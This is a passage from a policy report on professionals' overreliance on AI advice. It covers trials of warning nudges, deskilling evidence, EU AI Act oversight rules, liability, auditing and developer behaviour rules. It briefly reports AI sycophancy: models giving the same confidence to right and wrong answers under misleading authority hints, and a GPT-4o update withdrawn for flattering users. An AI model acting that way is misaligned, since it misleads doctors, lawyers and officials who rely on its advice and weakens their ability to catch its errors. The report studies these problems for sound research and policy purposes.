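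Seeing an AI's assessment first doesn't always change what doctors do. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics of a chatbot that assessed patients before they saw a specialist. Researchers could barely tell these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who had no chatbot. That is reassuring, but doctors who copied a sensible assessment might have written much the same notes as doctors who reached it themselves.

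### One answer, several answers or a critique

Developers often add an explanation to an AI's answer so that users can spot bad reasoning. But in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who got an explanation without cognitive forcing identified only 8% of the ingredients correctly when the AI was wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

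An AI should probably show professionals how to check its advice. Suppose a chatbot diagnoses a stroke and writes three paragraphs about why the symptoms fit. The explanation may all be true, but it gives the doctor nothing to check. If the chatbot adds that a torn aorta is also possible and suggests measuring blood pressure in both arms, she can do that check in a couple of minutes. A legal research tool can make its claims easy to check by linking each one to the paragraph of the judgment that supports it.

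Offering several possible answers may be better than offering one, because the alternatives remind the user of what else could be true. Everett and colleagues' AI offered five diagnoses and seven next steps for this reason. However, a list means more reading and perhaps more tests for unlikely diseases, and it doesn't help if the right diagnosis isn't on it.

Having AI critique the user's own reasoning also looks promising. In an earlier trial, physicians who used ordinary GPT-4 did hardly better than those without it. On the same cases, both groups in Everett and colleagues' trial gained at least seven points, which the researchers credit to a design that included critiques. But only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience may explain some of the gain. To find out what the critique adds, researchers would have to give physicians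 identical AI answers with and without one.

### Warning lights

A well-designed warning would make people check more when the AI is likely to be wrong and let them move quickly when it isn't. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (June 2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

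Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw a nudge that combined ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes, with a confidence rating and colored light for the case at hand. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but short of 100%, and green at 100%.

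Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For comparison, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the team's first trial. The result is encouraging for a simple addition to a screen, though the trial can't show which part of the nudge helped.

The trial's abstract gives one score for all six cases, but a hospital needs to know the effects on right and wrong advice separately. The nudge might have helped physicians reject wrong advice while making them doubt good advice. Half the recommendations were wrong, so the two effects must average 7.6 points. The table shows what that would mean in a clinic where the AI is wrong in only 5% of cases.

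| Assumed effect when advice is right | Implied effect when advice is wrong | Overall effect if 5% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| +4 points | +11.2 points | +4.4 points |
| None | +15.2 points | +0.8 points |
| −4 points | +19.2 points | −2.8 points |

The same trial result is therefore compatible with a useful improvement in everyday care and with a small loss.

The light can also be wrong. If it turns red for a correct diagnosis, the doctor may waste time or order an unnecessary scan. A green light on a wrong diagnosis is more dangerous because it gives her a reason to stop looking. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and doctors catch 40 of them without a light. With the light, they catch 60% of the errors marked red but only 10% of those marked green. The light then has to mark at least 60 of the 100 errors red for doctors to catch as many as they did without it.

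The light would probably work less well in practice than in the study, because the researchers planted the errors in the recommendations and the three LLMs were rating mistakes they hadn't made. When GPT-5.1 misses a torn aorta on its own, it may well rate its own diagnosis highly, and the other two may miss it too. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* found that LLMs given misleading hints from a supposed authority reported about the same confidence whether their answers were right or wrong.

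A follow-up trial should use mistakes the AI made on its own, including some with a green light. It should also test the accuracy figure separately, because Schlicker and colleagues suspect that telling people the AI's 96% score made them doubt themselves instead of the AI, the opposite of the nudge's purpose. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, extra information about an AI tool made no significant difference to physicians' confidence in their decisions.

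### Asking a second AI

A second chatbot's agreement is a weak check because current models often make the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots are each wrong on 100 of the same 1,000 cases. With an error correlation of about 0.4, as Chen found for current models, both would be wrong on about 46 cases.

If the two chatbots always give the same wrong answer in those cases, a doctor who consults both can expect the answers they agree on to be wrong about 5% of the time. That is better than the 10% error rate of one chatbot alone, but much worse than the 1% she could expect from independent advisers. The two would also disagree on 54 cases that the first chatbot got right, and she would have to investigate those too.

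A second AI is more useful when the first one's mistake came from the conversation. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated patients who described their symptoms in a biased way, which made six LLMs much less accurate. Adding a separate reasoning model restored most of the lost accuracy. A doctor should therefore give the second AI the facts of the case without her own guess or the first AI's answer. If she includes a guess, telling the AI she is unsure of it can help. Lopez and colleagues found that doing so recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes.

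Asking an AI the same question repeatedly can remove mistakes that it makes only some of the time. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the average share of the imaginary doctor's potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32% to 5%. The filter requires 20 times as much computing, and it can't remove a mistake that the AI makes every time. To catch such a mistake, a doctor needs information that no AI has seen, such as the blood pressure in the patient's other arm.

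### Do professionals lose skills by using AI?

All these safeguards work only if the person can recognize a mistake. *Deskilling* means losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool for it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, is the best-known evidence that using AI can erode professionals' skills. Four Polish centers introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies, but doctors still did some examinations without it. In these unaided colonoscopies, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and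 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Finding adenomas in six fewer patients out of every 100 would be serious, but the study wasn't a randomized comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. The earlier and later patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The later group included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, so that difference can't explain the drop. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, so they may have hurried through the unaided examinations without having lost any skill. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

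A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
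| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for patient differences, the less experienced doctors performed no better or worse after using AI than before, although three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The results for experienced doctors are precise enough to make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely. But the two studies used different AI products and counted different growths, so both results could be correct. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, also describes the evidence as reassuring. Together, these studies show that deskilling can happen, but not that it usually does.

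Colonoscopy AI only points at things on a screen, whereas a chatbot can do the whole task. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (April 2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues tested what happens when people lose access to a chatbot after about ten minutes of use. In two experiments, participants worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 and some without AI. Everyone then had to solve three more problems alone.

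| Last three problems | AI earlier | No AI earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Skipped, first experiment | 20% | 11% |
| Solved, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Skipped, second experiment | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the early problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second, they screened everyone with a test before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank to six points. The difference in how often people skipped problems could be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found that people did worse and gave up more often after losing the AI.

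How people used the AI seemed to affect how well they later did without it. In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who'd had no AI. Participants chose how to use it, so those who wanted answers may have been less motivated from the start, although they had done about as well as the others on the earlier test.

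People who had used AI had less practice and may have come to expect a quick answer, but they would not have forgotten fractions in ten minutes. Their pay didn't depend on their results, so they had less reason to keep trying than a lawyer with a client to protect. It is still unknown whether months of AI use at work have a larger effect.

### Skills that people never acquire

An experienced doctor whose skills have faded can probably regain them with practice, but a trainee who has used AI since medical school may never have learned them. Comparing doctors before and after they start using AI can't detect this failure to learn, because these trainees have no earlier period without AI. Researchers would have to give the same unaided test to trainees who learned with AI and trainees who learned without it.

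An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests why professionals need to keep their skills. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they thought came from an AI. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists got 46% right and inexperienced ones got 20%.

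As long as the AI is right, a hospital might see no difference between a radiologist who can check it and one who can't. If a generation of trainees never learns to work without the AI, the hospital may not find out until the experts have retired and the AI fails. Giving trainees hints instead of answers might help them learn. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with that, but only a trial that assigns trainees to get either hints or answers could show it.

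### Which skills can safely lapse?

Some skills aren't worth preserving. Tanner gives the example of Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery couldn't deal with complications because they didn't know how to open a patient's abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

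That skill could lapse because better tools reduced the need for it, but the skill of checking an AI is needed for as long as the AI makes mistakes that matter. A surgeon also finds out quickly if keyhole instruments can't stop the bleeding, whereas a doctor who reads a wrong but plausible diagnosis may not realize that she needs her own diagnostic skills.

A lawyer can forget how to format citations, since software can do it and anyone can check the result. She still needs to be able to read a judgment and work out what it decided, so that she can tell when an AI has misdescribed it. A doctor can look up drug doses instead of memorizing them, but she has to be able to examine a patient and think of a finding that would rule out the AI's diagnosis. An official who lets an AI summarize studies needs to be able to tell whether a study supports the summary's claim. All three also need to notice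 when they don't know the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people using AI rarely admit this.

Professionals may not be able to keep the skills they need to check AI advice unless they do some of the underlying work themselves. Lawyers usually learn to spot a misread judgment by reading many judgments, so a firm that gives all the reading to an AI may later find that its lawyers can't check the AI's work.

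### Practicing without AI

The Decoder reports that experts responded to the Polish study by calling for regular practice without AI. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes hospitals adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills. No trial has established how much practice without AI is enough.

When doctors practice without AI on real patients, those patients can lose the benefit of the AI. In a review of 44 randomized trials cited by Zhou, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, a doctor who performs 500 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for one in ten would miss adenomas in about four more patients a year. The real number may be smaller, since Zhou's own hospital found no benefit from the AI it tried.

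Professionals can get much of this practice without giving up AI advice on real work. Radiologists can read old scans with known outcomes, and lawyers can research questions that a court has since answered. Staff can also practice on real work by recording their own answer before seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this may preserve diagnostic skills, but it takes longer, and they didn't test its effect on skills.

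Practice sessions should include some wrong AI advice, because the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study differed mainly in how well they resisted it. Staff who do well alone but still accept the planted errors need practice in disagreeing with the AI as well as in working without it.

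## Choosing rules for institutions and AI developers

A hospital can retrain its staff and redesign its software, but it has little say in how a developer trains a model, and it rarely knows how many other hospitals rely on the same one. Courts, regulators and developers can do more about both problems. An AI's mistake spreads widely when the AI errs systematically, different systems make the same errors and people accept them. Each proposal in this section addresses one of these conditions.

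| Condition | Proposal | Existing example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes errors | Test each system before using it | University of Michigan's test of a sepsis model | Tests find faults that buyers missed |
| Systems share errors | Use several suppliers | Employers with different hiring models | Hiring records and simulations, no trial |
| Systems share errors | Keep some decisions AI-free | Bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin | Trials can measure what the AI changes |
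| Systems share errors | Track dependence and pool incident reports | Charlotin's database of court cases | Reveals patterns, effect on later errors unknown |
| People accept errors | Duties to verify and disclose | Court orders on AI-drafted filings | No trial |
| People accept errors | Human oversight | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Many experiments on people, none on the law itself |
| People accept errors | Liability | Malpractice law | No trial |
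| People accept errors | Rules for how AI gives advice | Claude's constitution | Informal comparisons |

Testing before use is the most direct of these, because correcting a model helps everyone who uses it. But the Michigan researchers published their results after hundreds of hospitals had installed the sepsis model. A buyer could run such a test on its own past cases before signing a contract. The main objection is that the results no longer apply once the developer updates the model, so the contract should require notice of updates and the buyer should repeat the test after each one.

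### Duties to verify and disclose

In May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI in a filing or that a person had checked its output. Other judges issued similar orders. A federal appeals court proposed its own version, then dropped it in 2024. US lawyers already had to make reasonable inquiries before signing a filing, so it is unclear how much a certificate adds. In 2024, the American Bar Association likewise applied existing duties of competence and honesty to AI, and advised that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task.

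English judges have put more weight on punishment. The High Court said in its 2025 *Ayinde* judgment that guidance alone was not enough, and warned that lawyers who cite fake cases risk contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

Sanctions mainly deter errors that courts notice. If courts catch 80% of invented cases and 10% of misdescribed ones, the expected penalty from a $5,000 fine is $4,000 for an invented case and $500 for a misdescribed one. A lawyer with limited time will therefore check that her cases exist before she checks what they decided, although a misdescribed case may do more damage.

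The recent fall in Charlotin's count doesn't show whether these rules work. Courts adopted the rules at different times, so researchers could compare error rates in filings before and after each rule took effect.

Disclosure works differently, by showing readers where to look more closely. Australia's employment department might have examined Deloitte's references sooner if Deloitte had said that AI helped produce them. But people may have good reason to hide their use of AI. In *Algorithmic Monoculture*, the blogger elmerdata (2026) cites a survey of 1,500 US hiring managers by the résumé company Resume Genius, in which 58% used AI to screen applications and 49% counted heavily AI-generated applications as a red flag. And once nearly everyone uses AI, readers learn very little from a label disclosing it. Stating which claims a person has checked against the original source would be more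 useful.

### The EU's human oversight rule

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include some AI used in courts, schools, asylum decisions and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate, to:

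- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone by their face or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. But if both people see the AI's match first, they may make the same mistake.

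None of this is legally binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as asylum and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

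The rule also doesn't cover much of the deference this report describes. Annex III covers AI intended to help judges research and apply the law, but not AI that helps lawyers do so. The rule probably doesn't apply when a doctor consults a general chatbot on her own initiative either, because the chatbot's developer didn't market it as a medical device.

Even where Article 14 applies, it requires less than it seems to. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that providers must enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but nobody is required to reduce it. The duty also falls on the provider, although the employer decides how many cases each person reviews. Awareness alone may do little to reduce the bias, since planted errors misled even the physicians trained in AI in Qazi and colleagues' first trial.

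Enforcement will also be difficult. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that Article 14 requires people to be *able* to override the AI, which a regulator can't easily verify. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but can't confirm that a tired official would press it.

### Green's objection and the replies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that they all assume, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggested that people can't. Such policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors blame the person who failed to catch the error.

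Experiments considerably support the first part of the argument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which Green and Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that when an AI was severely biased, even people who thought poorly of it shifted their choices toward its recommendations, by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. Requiring people to review an accurate AI's answers can even increase errors, because reviewers may introduce more than they correct.

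Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to show that it suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the evidence and approve or reject the plan.

One reply is that regulators can test oversight instead of abandoning it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers checking whether overseers detect and override errors, as an alternative to a checklist. Regulators who accept Green's evidence could use such a test as a standard that institutions pass or fail.

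Another reply is that overseers fail because of their working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends telling overseers that they may override the AI, training them on cases it got wrong, and protecting their careers if overriding slows them down. These measures are sensible, but no trial has shown that together they are enough. People and AI worked well together in the Nairobi clinics, where an AI assistant reduced errors, but there the AI was checking the clinicians.

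Oversight may have a purpose besides catching errors. *Better together* connects it to fairness, understood partly as accountability and empathy. Someone who loses her disability benefit may want to explain herself to a person who has to answer for the decision. That is a good reason to let her appeal to a human, but it doesn't make that person any better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

Green's argument is strong against laws that require a human reviewer but no check on what the reviewer catches, and weaker against oversight that has passed a test. Green's remedy is also untried on a large scale, and an agency that wants to save money may present its evidence selectively. Robodebt went ahead despite legal warnings, so the public stage of Green's proposal matters as much as the testing.

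### When the law encourages deference

A doctor can face a lawsuit for following an AI that was wrong or for overriding one that was right. If courts punish the second mistake more harshly, doctors may follow advice they don't believe.

Suppose a doctor has examined a patient and is 70% sure that the AI is wrong. If she follows it and it is wrong, she has a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit. If she overrides it and it was right, she has a 50% chance, because the record shows that she ignored a correct warning. Her overall risk of losing a lawsuit is therefore 7% if she follows the AI (0.7 × 10%) and 15% if she overrides it (0.3 × 50%). Overriding is legally safer for her only if she is more than 83% sure that the AI is wrong. If every doctor reasons this way, the profession loses most of the disagreements that could have exposed the AI's mistake.

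English law could add to this pressure. Under the 1957 *Bolam* case, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. If most doctors follow the same chatbot, its advice could come to define accepted practice. The 1997 *Bolitho* case limits this by requiring accepted practice to be logically defensible.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a doctor should be obliged to follow an AI only when an institution has validated the system and the doctor has enough information to judge its output in the case at hand. Better average accuracy alone would not create this duty. Other legal scholars expect malpractice law to require the use of superior machines in some kinds of diagnosis.

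Berz also notes that following official clinical guidelines is usually strong evidence of reasonable care, while doctors who depart from an established protocol need to explain why. So if a hospital writes an AI's recommendations into its protocols, it should give doctors an easy way to record why they disagreed. A court can assess a reason such as "blood pressure differs between the arms." Doctors might paste in stock phrases, but an auditor could look for those.

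Lawmakers could also shift some liability from doctors to developers. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) describes an argument that an AI system could count as a defective product if it makes effective oversight difficult, which would give developers a reason to make answers easier to check. The threat of liability might also lead them to add excessive warnings to every answer. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have helped people prove claims about harm from AI. Berz would let courts draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose records under its control. Courts in the Horizon cases instead presumed that computers worked properly, which protected the side that held the records.

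### Buying from different suppliers

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, recommend that governments buy AI from a wider range of suppliers, so that one model's faults affect fewer decisions.

The best real-world evidence comes from hiring. elmerdata summarizes a June 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by models from one vendor. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% for all ten. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, but it took 25. The researchers then scored 939 applicants on all 495 models that could apply to them, and every applicant passed at least one, so variety helped even among one vendor's models.

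LLMs from different companies may vary less than those models do, so a buyer should test how often two suppliers' LLMs make the same errors before paying for both.

Using more than one system can also reduce accuracy. If one system is wrong in 5% of cases and its rival in 8%, splitting 1,000 cases equally between them produces 65 errors, instead of the 50 expected from the better system alone. But a new fault in either system affects only half the cases. If the institution assigns cases at random, a sudden gap between the two halves' results will also help it notice the fault.

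Hedden and Raghavan, whose work elmerdata also describes, doubt that shared hiring algorithms are as harmful as critics claim. They argue that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go unhired whether employers share an algorithm or use different ones, and that using different ones favors applicants who have the resources to apply widely. This objection doesn't hold in medicine, because patients don't compete for correct diagnoses.

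### AI-free cases, registers and incident reports

An institution can also have staff decide a random share of cases without AI, as in the Dane County bail experiment. If AI-assisted decisions start to drift in one direction, these cases show what staff would have decided without AI.

A comparison group that works without AI has to be large. Showing reliably that AI lowers errors from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 cases with AI and 3,200 without. If the AI is better than the staff, people in the comparison group get worse decisions, so an institution should use such a group mainly where it doesn't yet know whether the AI or the staff are better. Staff who have used the AI for years may also have learned to decide as it does, which would hide some of its effect.

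No single institution can see how much a profession depends on one system. A regulator could find out by requiring hospitals or courts to register which systems they use, including the model each product runs on. Suppose 65% of hospitals use one product, 20% a second and 15% a third. If the two smaller products run on the same model, the profession has only two sources of advice.

Little of this monitoring exists. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that frameworks such as the EU AI Act offer only limited tools for assessing shared dependence on a model. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but the audits don't measure how many employers use the same tool. Enforcement has been weak too. According to elmerdata, state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found at least 17 compliance problems, while the city had found only one in the same group. Finance is somewhat ahead.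 In April 2025, the Bank of England warned that traders who rely on a few AI models could take increasingly similar positions.

Incident reports can reveal a pattern that no single workplace would notice. If an AI misses two torn aortas a year at each of 300 hospitals, every hospital may blame bad luck, but a shared database would contain 600 cases a year. Doctors will report few of them if they expect the reports to be used in lawsuits. In aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and American pilots and other aviation staff who report safety problems promptly get some protection from penalties. Institutions also need audits to find the errors that nobody noticed.

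### An audit with blind review

A benefits agency that decides 40,000 claims a year with AI help could check whether at least 2% of its decisions are wrong by reviewing a random sample. Two experienced reviewers would separately decide each sampled claim from the original file, without using AI or seeing the AI's recommendation or the official's decision. If either reviewer disagreed with the original decision, a third would settle it.

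If 2% of decisions are wrong, the sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one of them is:

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.02) ≈ 149**

| Goal | Decisions to review |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of including at least one error | 149 |
| 95% chance of finding one if reviewers recognize only 80% of errors | 186 |
| Estimating the error rate to within about one percentage point | About 750 |

If each review takes half an hour, two reviewers need about 150 hours in total for the smallest sample. The third reviewer matters because careful people also make mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly disputes 3% of correct decisions will raise about four false alarms in 149 files, more than the three real errors expected in the sample.

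Reviewers can still miss a shared error when they use a simple random sample. Suppose the 800 wrong decisions all concern self-employed people, who make up a tenth of claimants. The sample would include about 15 self-employed claimants and three errors, which reviewers might mistake for isolated slips. But the error rate among the self-employed is 20%, so reviewing 14 of their files gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The agency should therefore sample each major type of claim separately.

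Researchers used a similar method in the Nairobi clinics, but it works less well when the rules are vague. If two qualified reviewers read "basic life needs" differently, the agency should report the disagreement and clarify the rule before counting either reading as a mistake.

### Rules for how AI gives advice

Developers can also change how people receive an AI's answers. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) drafts text that developers could add to the documents describing how their models should behave. The AI would advise users but leave decisions to them. It would ask for missing facts, suggest options the user hadn't considered and disagree openly when it had reason to. For an unusually important decision, it might ask whether the user should be making it quickly or alone.

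In one of Forethought's test scenarios, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after worrying safety test results. In the suggested reply, the AI questions whether pausing and continuing are the only options, and proposes others, such as a 90-day pause with set conditions for resuming. It also warns that most people in that position would overrate their own company's safety culture. When the researcher tried the scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the models often went straight into detailed analysis without questioning how the user was making the decision.

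That comparison was informal, and Forethought calls its conclusions very tentative. The author wrote the ideal replies and also judged the real ones, and nobody measured whether users made better decisions. The draft acknowledges that users may find such advice preachy.

The draft could also create a new kind of uniformity. In another scenario, a Senate aide asks which health bills to prioritize, and the AI adds that a pandemic preparedness bill deserves attention even though it won't win votes. That advice may be excellent, but if every aide in Congress gets it from the same model, one developer's view of what matters reaches the whole legislature. Forethought asks the AI to flag such points openly, which lets each aide reject them but doesn't make them less widespread.

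In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research consider future AI systems that find and spread knowledge with little human direction. They want such systems to demonstrate competence, make claims that people can test and refute, and show intellectual virtues. They also propose technical records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. The records would help a reader see that ten articles all drew on one AI answer. The framework is conceptual, and they report no experiment on whether it reduces errors or deference.

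Some developers have published rules about users' independent judgment. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss Claude's constitution, a 20,000-word document that Anthropic uses directly in training. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or steer them toward an agenda of the models' own.

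A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too sycophantic, although the company's Model Spec already warned against sycophancy. Developers also have a commercial reason to enforce such rules loosely, since users in Sharma and colleagues' study often gave high ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

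*AI constitutions are a tool to reduce societal scale risk* proposes more rules on reasoning and decision support, and calls for researchers to test them. A developer could randomly assign users to a model with or without Forethought's text, plant errors in some of the advice, and count how many each group catches. The developer should also count how many different options each group considers, in case the text makes users' decisions more alike.

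Governments might want to make such rules compulsory, but in the United States they could face First Amendment challenges. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research organization, argues that AI constitutions contain protected speech. A public agency can avoid much of that dispute by setting conditions on the AI it buys. It could require a chatbot for its own staff to link each claim to its source and state what information is missing, then test whether this helps staff catch more errors.
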